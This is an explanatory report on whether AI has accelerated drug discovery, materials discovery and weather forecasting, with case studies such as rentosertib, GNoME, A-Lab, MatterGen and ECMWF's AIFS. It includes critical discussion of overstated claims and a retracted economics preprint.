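Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the best-documented case, because the company used AI to find both the target and the molecule and has published most of the steps. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, and the approved drugs only slow the decline.

Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, used a program called PandaOmics to look for a protein that a fibrosis drug could target. They gave it data on gene activity in patients' lung tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers, grants and trial records. The program scored proteins by several methods and ranked them. To check its models, the team had trained them on data from before a certain date and tested whether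 they picked out proteins that drug companies took up later. For fibrosis, the team limited the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and kept only those that were fairly novel and that a small molecule could plausibly block. The kinase TNIK ranked first.

TNIK was a new target for this disease, but earlier work had linked it to several of the signalling pathways that drive scarring. Cancer researchers had already made molecules that block it, and the archive held experimental structures of two of them bound to the protein. A second program, Chemistry42, used such structures to propose new molecules for the same pocket. The first ones chemists made bound TNIK tightly, but they dissolved poorly and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. Further rounds of design and testing fixed both problems.

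The team had its candidate about 18 months after it began looking for a target. *AI Meets IPF*, an account by Insilico scientists on Springer Nature Communities, puts the time from the start of the project to the first human test at 30 months, about two years less than the 4.5 years used above. Other Insilico projects were about as fast. In 2025, the company said that its 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024 took 12 to 18 months each on average, and that chemists made only 60 to 200 molecules per project. These are the company's own figures, and they leave out any project that never produced a candidate.

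After a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, 71 patients at 22 sites in China joined a Phase 2a trial, a small first test in people with the disease. Doctors randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 patients in each group, and neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups.

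The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Patients on the highest single dose, 60 milligrams once a day, gained an average of 98.4 millilitres (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while patients on placebo lost an average of 20.3 (95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6). If the groups are treated as independent, the difference of about 119 millilitres has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 10 worse than placebo to 245 better, so chance could still explain it. Individual readings are also noisy, and two patients' lung volumes differed by more than 600 millilitres between screening and the start of treatment. Zuojun Xu, the lead investigator, cautioned that the groups were small and that larger trials would have to confirm the result.

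Rentosertib's effect can be compared with that of nerandomilast, a newer drug for the same disease that did not come from an AI company. *Effect of Nerandomilast in US Patients with Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* covers the 196 American patients in a Phase 3 trial of 1,177. Over 52 weeks, patients on placebo lost 258 millilitres of lung capacity and those on the higher dose lost 126, a difference of 132. Rentosertib's apparent effect after 12 weeks is nearly as large, which is encouraging, but 12 weeks is too short to tell whether it lasts in a disease that progresses over years.

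The Phase 3 trial will compare rentosertib with placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports the company's planned dates, which are in the last four rows of the table.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies TNIK as a target |
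| 2021 | Chemists settle on the candidate molecule |
| 2022 | Phase 1 |
| June 2023 to August 2024 | Phase 2a |
| September 2026 | First Phase 3 patient |
| November 2028 | Last Phase 3 patient joins |
| December 2029 | First results |
| March 2030 | Application to regulators |
| September 2030 | Approval |

If the plan holds, rentosertib's whole path will have taken nearly 11 years. With 4.5 pre-clinical years instead of 2.5, it would have taken nearly 13, so the overall speed-up is about 1.2 times. The wait between the last Phase 2a patient and the first Phase 3 patient was 25 months, about as long as AI saved at the start. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that AI helps a company reach a candidate quickly, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

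### Pass rates in trials

AI could also help by producing drugs that fail less often. Most articles quote figures from a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG). By the end of 2023, 24 AI-discovered molecules had completed Phase 1 and 21 of them (88 percent) had succeeded, against a historical average of 40 to 65 percent, according to the review *Redefining drug discovery*. In Phase 2 the success rate was about 40 percent, which BCG considered normal for the industry. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook, a data company, compared this rate with an industry average of 29 percent but noted that AI companies had completed only ten Phase 2 trials. With 4 successes in 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

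The best newer figures come from IQVIA, a company that collects health data. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies passed Phase 1 in the latest three-year window, a much higher rate than other programmes at companies of the same type and size. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well, and too few programmes had finished Phase 3 to compare. IQVIA confirmed that each programme had used AI, which left a fairly small group.

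| | BCG, to 2023 | IQVIA, 2026 | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 88 percent (21 of 24) | 75 percent | 40 to 65 percent |
| Phase 2 | about 40 percent (10 trials) | same as similar companies | 29 to 40 percent |
| Phase 3 | none finished | too few to analyse | 58 percent |

The Phase 1 advantage also appeared in a second study with a better comparison group, so it is probably real, though smaller than the BCG figure suggested. It is less certain that AI caused it. Andreas Bender and colleagues, cited in the cancer review, point out that most AI-derived programmes involve well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland likewise says that the largest share of IQVIA's programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target. Another review, *Computer-aided drug discovery*, attributes the many cancer drugs among them to the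 large amount of data on kinases, and warns against treating lists of AI drugs in trials as evidence of lower failure rates. A fair test would compare AI and non-AI molecules aimed at equally familiar targets, which neither BCG nor IQVIA did.

A molecule can also pass Phase 1 easily and then fail in Phase 2 because the two trials test different things. As *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains, Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and clears it. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the molecule's target helps patients. Design programs learn from large datasets on how molecules behave, but far less data exists on which targets matter in people. For example, BenevolentAI's skin drug BEN-2293 met its safety goal in a trial of 91 adults with eczema but failed to reduce itching or inflammation.

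Better results in Phase 1 alone bring limited savings. If 75 percent of drugs pass it instead of 52, and later pass rates stay the same, 11 of every 100 entrants reach the market instead of 8. But a company must still run between six and seven Phase 2 programmes for each approval, so the saving is in Phase 1, usually the cheapest of the three phases. ProMarket reports that BCG itself judged the net effect positive but modest.

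### What counts as AI-discovered

No regulator defines the term "AI-discovered", so counts vary a lot. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy, cites an analysis from the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology that found 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies. Sixty had completed Phase 1 and eight had completed Phase 2. BCG's analysis had ten Phase 2 results two years earlier, so the two analyses must have included different drugs. Another tracker reports more than 173 programmes in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. That growth is probably exaggerated, because two dozen is the number that had finished Phase 1, while the BCG analysis found 67 AI-discovered molecules in trials in 2023.

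The label "AI drug" covers both rentosertib, for which AI proposed the target and the molecule, and existing projects in which a program only helped to screen compounds. Generate:Biomedicines began Phase 3 trials of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, in December 2025, nine months before the first patient in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial. The company used AI to engineer the antibody, but its target, TSLP, is a protein that an approved asthma drug already blocks. Which of the two was the first AI drug to reach Phase 3 depends on whether AI must also have proposed the target.

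By the end of July 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug whose molecule AI had discovered, according to industry trackers that IntuitionLabs cites. However, AI has helped find a new use for an existing drug. In February 2020, BenevolentAI's scientists used its software to identify baricitinib, an approved arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. The FDA allowed emergency use that November and gave full approval for Covid-19 in 2022. Because baricitinib had a known safety record, it could go almost straight into large trials.

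### Delayed effect or ceiling

The lack of approvals so far is weak evidence against AI drug discovery. The first AI-designed drug to enter a human trial was DSP-1181, which the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo Dainippon Pharma began testing in January 2020. At the average speed, a drug that entered trials then would be approved in mid-2030. The molecules now in Phase 2 were also designed with older software, mostly before AlphaFold 2's predictions were available. A project begun with the tools of 2026 might have a candidate by 2028 and an approval in the late 2030s. Hill and Stein found no detectable shift in drug screening towards newly predicted proteins by 2024, which is consistent with this kind of delay.

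However, the current group of drugs is too small to change the industry's output much, even if it does well. If 8 to 11 percent of the 117 drugs reach the market, that would be 9 to 13 approvals over a decade or more. By comparison, IQVIA counted 79 new active substances that reached patients somewhere in the world in 2025 alone. In BCG's 2024 analysis, AI-discovered molecules made up only about 1 percent of drugs in clinical development.

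Clinical trials may also permanently limit how much AI can speed up drug development. They take up most of the development time, and Roland reports that the industry's total development times lengthened in 2025 to match the longest of the past decade, partly because companies took longer to enrol patients and waited longer between trials. Designing a drug quickly does not guarantee that it will succeed. Exploratory research for DSP-1181 took under a year instead of the usual four and a half years, but its developers dropped it after Phase 1 although it seemed safe. Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind's parent company set up in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 but had not announced a drug in human trials by that July. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had moved the target for its first trial from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026.

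Much of a trial's length could be cut. Insilico plans to spend 26 months enrolling 320 patients, each of whom will take the drug for 12 months. If it could enrol everyone within three months, rentosertib could win approval almost two years sooner, a saving nearly as large as the one AI made in the laboratory. Software that matches patients to trials might speed up enrolment, but hospitals would still have to open sites and patients would still have to agree to take part. The 52 weeks of treatment and some months of review would remain, unless regulators accepted an early sign of benefit, such as a change in a blood protein, in place of a year of lung measurements.

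How long one drug takes to develop also does not determine how many drugs the industry produces each year. Companies could run more trials side by side, but each one needs patients and money, and cheaper discovery frees only a little of either. A higher pass rate in Phase 2 would avoid that problem because the same trials would produce more drugs. Doubling the rate from 29 to 58 percent would double approvals, even if no trial went faster. A jump that large would be clear after about 20 completed Phase 2 programmes, but distinguishing a rate of 40 percent from 29 percent would take about 140. The 2026 count included eight completed programmes.

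## Materials discovery

Chemists who want a new solid for a battery or a computer chip choose a candidate, make it, and test whether it is useful, much as drug companies do. AI has changed the first step most. Since 2023 companies have used it to propose hundreds of thousands of new crystals, several times more than chemists have ever made, and have announced them as discoveries. Chemists have since made far fewer of them, and several of the best-known successes turned out to be known compounds.

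The work concerns inorganic crystals, which are solids such as salts, ceramics and metal alloys in which one arrangement of atoms repeats in every direction. A site is an atom's position in the repeating arrangement.

### What it means to predict a stable crystal

A crystal is stable if it cannot lower its energy by turning into something else. For a compound that nobody has made, researchers calculate the energy with density functional theory, a standard approximation to the quantum mechanics of electrons. They then compare it with the energies of all known materials made of the same elements.

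Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with an energy of −100 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom relative to the pure elements. Someone proposes a new compound, A₃B. The same four atoms could instead exist as two atoms of pure A, at zero, and one unit of AB, at −100 per atom, for an average of −50. If A₃B has an energy of −70, it is 20 meV per atom below this mixture and should be stable. At −40, it could lower its energy by separating into A and AB. Materials scientists call the line through the lowest-energy mixtures the convex hull and count a compound as stable if it lies on the hull.

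The hull changes as researchers add compounds. If they later calculate that A₂B has an energy of −95, then a mixture of A₂B and pure A with the composition of A₃B has an energy of −71.25. A₃B, which looked stable at −70, now lies just above the hull.

Chemists may not be able to make a compound that lies on the hull, and many real materials lie above it. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only about half of experimentally reported inorganic crystals lie on the hull. Of the rest, 90 percent lie within 67 meV per atom of it. The hull calculation assumes a temperature of absolute zero and a perfectly ordered crystal, while chemists usually make these solids in a furnace.

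To make a predicted compound, a chemist chooses starting powders, heats them, and checks the product by X-ray powder diffraction, whose pattern of peaks depends on how the atoms are arranged. Someone must then measure the compound's properties, learn to make it in quantity, and build it into a device. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* that chemists usually call a compound a "material" only once it has shown some use.

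### GNoME

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, short for Graph Networks for Materials Exploration. It started from the Materials Project, a free database of calculated crystals that Berkeley Lab (2023) had built up over more than a decade. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. Programs generate candidates, either by modifying known crystals or by trying chemical formulas more randomly.
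2. A neural network, which represents each crystal as a graph of connected atoms, predicts which candidates are stable.
3. Density functional theory checks those predictions.
4. The results go back into the training data, and the loop starts again.

The share of the network's picks that passed the check rose from under 10 percent at first to over 80 percent by the end. Each hour of slow calculation therefore yielded at least eight times as many stable crystals, a large task speed-up. The project found 2.2 million crystals below the earlier hull, of which about 380,000 lie on the final hull. The rest dropped out as better competing crystals were found, like A₃B in the example. The number of known stable crystals, calculated or made, rose from 48,000 to 421,000.

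Merchant and Cubuk equate the 2.2 million crystals with nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. They also say earlier computational projects had found 28,000 stable crystals in about a decade. At that rate, finding 2.2 million would take about 790 years, which is probably where the figure comes from. If so, it compares two methods of prediction and doesn't measure how long chemists would need to make the crystals.

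Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the materials GNoME predicted, which is the best evidence that its predictions describe real compounds. Those chemists were not following GNoME's suggestions, so the matches are a fair test of accuracy, but they don't show a speed-up because the compounds would exist without GNoME. The 736 are also about 0.2 percent of the 380,000 predictions, and chemists tend to attempt compounds that already look plausible, so the matches provide little evidence about the stranger predictions.

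### Known crystals under new formulas

Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found "scant evidence" of predictions that were at once novel, credible and useful. They read the first 250 entries in a public selection of the results, then drew ten at random from the full list of 384,870. All ten had a matching structure in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which collects crystals that chemists have made and measured. About 42,000 entries, or 11 percent, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and promethium, which rules out nearly any practical use.

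Their most serious objection concerns compositional disorder, in which different elements share the same sites in a crystal at random. For example, potassium can replace any fraction of the sodium in table salt. One GNoME entry, a compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen, puts the terbium and samarium atoms on separate sites. The two metals have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real crystal they would almost certainly share sites. With the metals mixed, the crystal has the known structure of a lanthanum compound.

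Heat favours a random arrangement of elements in a crystal. If two elements share a set of sites evenly, mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C that is about 76 meV. The ordered crystal is more stable only if keeping the elements apart lowers the energy by more than this, and for two metals as alike as terbium and samarium it lowers the energy by almost nothing. The mixing term is zero at absolute zero, so a calculation at that temperature always shows the ordered version as at least as stable. GNoME could therefore list many "new" crystals that are ordered versions of familiar disordered ones.

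Google DeepMind rejected the criticism. It told 404 Media "We stand by all claims" in the GNoME paper (*Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*), pointed to hundreds of predicted materials that chemists had already made, and said that using known structures with different elements was part of the design. That is a reasonable way to search, but it weakens the headline count, because swapping one metal for a similar one in a known structure is a small discovery at best. Cheetham and Seshadri still think the underlying approach is sound and expect the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds.

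Ten entries are too few to judge 380,000, so Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, estimated the scale of the problem. They trained a neural network on 60 percent of 118,684 experimental structures to predict from a chemical formula alone whether a compound is disordered, meaning that different elements share a site. It was right about 90 percent of the time on the 30 percent held back for testing. It classed 39 to 47 percent of the predicted compounds in the Materials Project as disordered, and 80 to 84 percent of those in GNoME.

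The GNoME estimate is less certain than the classifier's accuracy suggests because GNoME's formulas differ greatly from those in the training data, and Jakob and colleagues attach significant uncertainty to the result. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports that an automatic search found a recorded disordered parent for only 0.73 percent of a sample of 50,000 GNoME crystals. The paper treats this as a lower bound, since the search can find only parents that chemists have already recorded, and manual inspection turned up plausible parents for many more. The two figures are compatible, though the true share could be well below 80 percent.

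Even the higher estimate leaves about 89,000 to 111,000 candidate formulas, or 16 to 20 percent of the 554,054 entries in the version of the GNoME list that Jakob and colleagues used. For comparison, the ICSD has about 138,000 different formulas in all. An ordered calculation can also help estimate the properties of a disordered compound. The question is how many of the remaining candidates a laboratory can make.

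### A-Lab

On the day Google DeepMind announced GNoME, researchers at Berkeley Lab reported on A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that seemed able to make predicted materials. Robots mixed and heated powders and took X-ray patterns of the products. Software worked out what had formed and adjusted the recipe if an attempt failed. The team chose 58 targets that the Materials Project listed as theoretical, meaning that they did not appear in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD). According to Chemistry World (2024), A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days, or about six per target. The team reported 41 new compounds, a success rate of 71 percent.

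Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and Robert Palgrave of University College London led a re-analysis of A-Lab's X-ray data. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that A-Lab had made no new material. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds, which the software had identified as the predicted ordered versions. In other cases, known compounds or mixtures of them fit the X-ray pattern better. A few products were correctly identified but had already been reported.

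An ordered crystal has a larger repeating block than its disordered version, which should add peaks to the diffraction pattern. A-Lab's software adjusted a model of the predicted crystal until it roughly fitted the measurements, a procedure called Rietveld refinement, but did not check whether a simpler disordered model fitted just as well. The choice of targets had made misidentification likely. The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and the ICSD lacks many of them, so a known disordered compound could easily be mistaken for one that had never been made.

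Gerbrand Ceder, who led A-Lab with Yan Zeng, had replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023 with further data that he argued confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a human could refine the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The team later published a correction. According to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann et al., 2026), the team lowered the count to 36 of 57, explained that the targets were new to its prediction platform, and counted partly disordered versions as successes.

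On that reading, A-Lab demonstrated automation. Its robots and software made something close to the requested compound in most cases with little human help, which Leeman and colleagues call impressive. The evidence does not support the claim that it discovered 41 new compounds in 17 days, a pace of nearly 900 a year.

### MatterGen

Microsoft's MatterGen, which Zeni and colleagues published in January 2025, generates crystals directly instead of filtering a long list of candidates. It is a diffusion model, the kind of system behind many image generators, and researchers can tune it to propose crystals with a chosen property. As a demonstration, the team used it to design compounds that would be hard to compress, then made one of them, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆. The tantalum and chromium in the product were mixed at random, and the team presented it as a disordered form of the new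 compound.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, identifies Microsoft's sample as a compound that chemists first described in 1971, in which equal amounts of tantalum and chromium share the same sites. Juelsholt found that this structure, with some leftover chromium oxide, fit Microsoft's X-ray data better than the published model did. The published model had also assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated proportions of the two metals. In Juelsholt's refit, tantalum makes up 43 percent of the metal atoms, which is closer to the 50 percent in the 1971 compound than to the 33 percent that MatterGen had proposed.

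Zeni and colleagues' novelty check missed the known compound, even though it was in their reference set and three ordered versions of it were in the training data. Chemists disagree about whether a new proportion of the same elements in the same structure can ever count as a new material. Juelsholt accepts that it can when the exact proportion improves a property, but the new sample did not improve on the known compound, which is slightly harder to compress, at 181 gigapascals against a measured 169 for the new sample. One compound is weak evidence about the rest of MatterGen's output, but it was the one that Microsoft made to show that the method works.

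### How often predicted compounds form

The most direct test of the databases' predictions is to try to make the predicted compounds and count how many form. Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida tried to make 34 predicted three-element compounds from the Materials Project and two similar databases, OQMD and Alexandria. They melted the elements together in an electric arc, then heated some samples at 1,000 °C for a week.

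Eight of the 34 formed either the predicted structure or another ordered structure with the same formula. Eleven formed mixtures in which elements shared sites, another eleven split into other compounds, and four gave patterns that the team could not interpret. A later literature search showed that chemists had already reported three of the eight successes. Three of the 34, or 9 percent, met the team's strictest standard for a new material, which required an ordered compound whose formula nobody had reported.

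Earlier tests gave very different results. Gautier and colleagues predicted compounds within a single family, where chemists have a good theory of which combinations of elements are stable. Narayan and colleagues tried sulfides and selenides. Prein and colleagues took targets from a database, as the Florida team did.

| Test | Attempted | Made, by the team's own count | Not previously reported |
|---|---|---|---|
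| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| A-Lab, after its correction | 57 | 36 | 0, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 to 5, depending on the definition |

The narrowest search, which used ordinary calculations and a rule chemists already trusted, produced the best result. Its compounds also lay much further below the hull. The six purest had margins of at least 130 meV per atom, about five times the typical margin of the Florida team's successes. Errors in the calculation and the effects of heat matter less when the margin is that large.

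Better filters could raise the success rate a lot. Eleven of the 34 Florida targets passed three filters: Jakob and colleagues' model predicted a low chance of disorder, the compound lay below the hull in OQMD, and a further calculation found that its structure could withstand small vibrations. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team found this combination after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new compounds, but it uses only existing models and takes little computing. Machine learning may help more by ruling out bad candidates than by adding new ones.

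Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 lie below the hull in one and above it in another.

### Synthesis as the bottleneck

Before GNoME, researchers already had about 48,000 crystals calculated to be stable, and chemists had made only about 20,000 of them. GNoME made the number of untried candidates, then about 28,000, more than ten times larger, but a shortage of candidates was not holding the field back. Similarly, Schoop told 404 Media that chemists know about 50,000 distinct inorganic crystals and have measured the properties of only a fraction.

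A-Lab attempted 58 compounds in 17 days. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to try once each of the 380,000 compounds waiting to be made. Three hundred laboratories could do it in about a year, if software could read the results reliably and the standard recipe of mixing and heating powders suited every compound.

Solid-state synthesis does not suit every compound, because reactions in solids often stop at the wrong product. Schlesinger and colleagues, including Nathan Szymanski, first author of the A-Lab paper, compare two lanthanum oxides that both lie a little over 30 meV above the hull. LaGaO₃ has only weak competitors, but LaNb₃O₉ competes with a compound that forms much more readily from the same powders, and LaNb₃O₉ itself tends to react further to form that compound. Chemists have made both oxides, but by their measure the recipe for LaNb₃O₉ is far less selective,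 a difference that distance from the hull does not show.

They applied such measures to 2,673 oxides that another generative model had proposed. About 60 percent lay more than 100 meV above the hull, which makes synthesis unlikely. Of the remaining 1,057, about 60 percent had no recipe likely to favour the target over competing phases. That leaves roughly 420, or 16 percent of the original list. Four machine-learning models that predict whether a compound can be made generally overestimated how many of these oxides could be.

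Those models lack examples of failure because chemists seldom publish their failed attempts. The training data contain thousands of successes but don't distinguish impossible compounds from ones nobody has tried. A model can recognize 80 to 90 percent of the compounds known to be makeable and still wrongly label far too many others as makeable. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, likewise blame scarce data and the complexity of synthesis, and argue that AI needs to be combined with chemical insight. Robotic laboratories could help, even when they discover nothing, by recording every failed attempt.

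### Output of the field

Hill and Stein counted protein deposits before and after AlphaFold 2, but nobody appears to have published a similar count of new inorganic compounds per year. The ICSD would be the natural source, but its total is a poor measure of new compounds because it includes repeat measurements. The roughly 220,000 entries that Jakob and colleagues analysed cover only about 138,000 different formulas. The tests above produced a few dozen new compounds at most, far too few to make a noticeable difference in a database of that size.

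Early autonomous laboratories had a narrow scope and relied on human-written rules, according to a review by Lee, Yoo and colleagues, *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*. No product on sale appears to contain a crystal that GNoME or MatterGen first proposed. Three years is too short to expect one, because a new material needs so much testing and scaling up between the first sample and the factory, so the absence of one is weak evidence about the predictions' eventual value.

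### The Toner-Rodgers preprint

For about six months, one paper seemed to measure the effects of an AI tool all the way through to new products. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a company with more than 1,000 researchers that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to its teams in random order. According to The Decoder (2025), the paper reported that teams with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations than teams without it.

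The field had lacked this kind of evidence. Random assignment would have dealt with the selection effect, and the three figures covered a laboratory's output, patents and products in one study. The figures also fell from one stage to the next, as one would expect from the bottleneck argument, which made them easy to believe.

The paper spread quickly, although no journal had accepted it. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered it, and Futurism reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, called it "fantastic". Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* also lists mentions by The Economist, by the Congressional Research Service, which advises the United States Congress, on 27 March 2025, and by Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, in her speech *The transformative power of AI* on 1 April 2025. MIT had already begun an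 internal review in early February but kept it confidential.

On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (MIT, 2025) that it has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. MIT had asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the preprint server and had contacted the economics journal that was considering it. Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor, whom the paper thanks in a footnote, had raised the concerns with the university. They said that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. Toner-Rodgers has left MIT, and the university has not published the details of its review, citing student privacy law.

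The 44 percent figure is therefore not evidence for or against acceleration. Forecasts and policy papers from late 2024 and early 2025 that cite a large measured gain in materials research may rely on it.

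## Weather forecasting

Unlike drug discovery and materials science, weather forecasting has a long record of how fast it was improving before AI arrived. Meteorologists have scored their forecasts in much the same way for decades, and they find out within days whether a forecast was right, whereas chemists can wait years to learn whether a predicted crystal exists.

Since 2022, technology companies and weather services have built models that learn from past weather instead of calculating from the laws of physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics model that many meteorologists treat as the standard. On 25 February 2025, it also put its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into daily operation.

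### From observations to a forecast

A physics-based forecast begins with an estimate of the atmosphere's present state. ECMWF makes this estimate by combining its previous short forecast with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations (ECMWF, 2025). Meteorologists call this step data assimilation and its result an analysis. The analysis gives the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a global grid. A supercomputer then solves the equations for how air, heat and moisture move, advancing in short time steps to day 15. The grid points in ECMWF's model are about 9 km apart on each of 137 vertical levels.

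AIFS replaces only the equation-solving step. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that takes in the current analysis and the one from six hours earlier, and outputs the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. The program then feeds this output back in as if it were a new analysis to get the state at 12 hours. Forty rounds produce a ten-day forecast.

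The team trained the network in two stages. In the first, the network made single six-hour forecasts for dates from 1979 to 2022, and the training program adjusted it to reduce the squared difference between each forecast and the weather that followed. In the second, the network forecast from its own output for up to 12 steps, or 72 hours, because small errors build up when a model starts from its own predictions. Training takes about three days on a European supercomputer. A ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on one graphics chip.

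### Skill and lead time

Lead time is the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes. Skill is the improvement in accuracy over a simple baseline, such as the average weather for the season. The US National Hurricane Center calculates it as

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b,

where e_b is the average error of the baseline and e_f that of the forecast. In 2025 the centre's two-day forecasts for Atlantic storms missed the storm's position by 53.4 nautical miles on average. A baseline that used only past storm tracks and the storm's current motion missed by 190.6, so the skill was 72 percent.

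Forecasts become less accurate as lead time grows, because small errors in the estimate of the atmosphere's starting state spread and multiply. Meteorologists can therefore express an improvement in days of lead time. If a new model's six-day forecast is as accurate as the old model's five-day forecast, the gain is one day.

Simmons and Hollingsworth, in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, found that forecasts of pressure patterns in the northern hemisphere had improved by about one day in a decade. According to The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather*, that pace has held since 1980, so a one-week forecast is now about as good as a three-day forecast was then.

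Weather services also run a model many times from slightly different starting points, because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. This set of runs is called an ensemble. If 20 of 50 runs produce rain, the chance of rain is about 40 percent. ECMWF added an ensemble version of AIFS on 1 July 2025.

### The measured gains

Both versions of AIFS beat the physics model on most measures in 2025. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports errors typically 5 to 15 percent lower for forecasts a few days to two weeks ahead. Forecasts of rain and snow improved by about 10 percent, equivalent to half a day to a day of lead time. Moldovan and colleagues tested the single-run version on 2023, a year outside its training data. For temperature and pressure patterns in the northern hemisphere, it gained 12 to 24 hours of lead time over the physics model in forecasts three to ten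 days ahead. For sunlight at ground level and wind at turbine height, it gained about a day.

At the historical rate of one day per decade, a lead of 12 to 24 hours equals 5 to 10 years of ordinary progress. This conversion is rougher for rain, because the historical rate comes from pressure forecasts. ECMWF reports that an ordinary upgrade of its physics model in June 2023 improved rain forecasts by about a quarter of a day, so the AIFS lead on rain equals two to four upgrades of that size. By both measures the gain is large, and it came within about three years of the first learned models that could compete with physics-based ones.

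AIFS also uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast that the physics model uses. ECMWF's total energy use does not fall by the same factor, because the centre still runs the physics model and still has to produce the analysis. The main benefit of using less energy per forecast is that meteorologists can make more forecasts. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026), by the hurricane specialist of a Florida television station, reports that Google DeepMind raised the size of its hurricane ensemble from 50 runs in 2025 to as many as 1,000 in 2026. A larger ensemble might catch unlikely but dangerous outcomes, though it is too early to know how much it helps.

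### Where the physics model still does better

AIFS does well on error scores partly because it forecasts moderate values when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose 20 millimetres of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast of 20 millimetres for one town and none for the other is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 20 millimetres in both towns, for a total squared error of 800, so its average is 400. A forecast of 10 millimetres for each town is always wrong by 10 in both, for a total of only 200, but it never predicts the downpour that is certain to hit one of them.

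A network trained on squared error learns to blur its forecasts. Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS predicts too few days with more than 10 millimetres of rain, and the physics model scores better above that threshold. AIFS also predicts too many half-cloudy skies and too few that are clear or fully overcast. AIFS's coarser grid, with points about 31 km apart instead of 9, adds to the blurring by averaging out small, intense features.

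The ensemble version blurs forecasts less, since its training rewards a realistic spread of outcomes instead of a single safe average. It still does poorly on extremes. When Storm Hans dropped up to 446 millimetres of precipitation in 24 hours on parts of the southern Alps in April 2025, both the AIFS and physics ensembles predicted too little, and Lang and Magnusson found in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the AIFS shortfall was larger. But the same article reports AIFS errors up to 25 percent lower than the physics ensemble's for conditions higher in the atmosphere, so blurring cannot explain the whole advantage.

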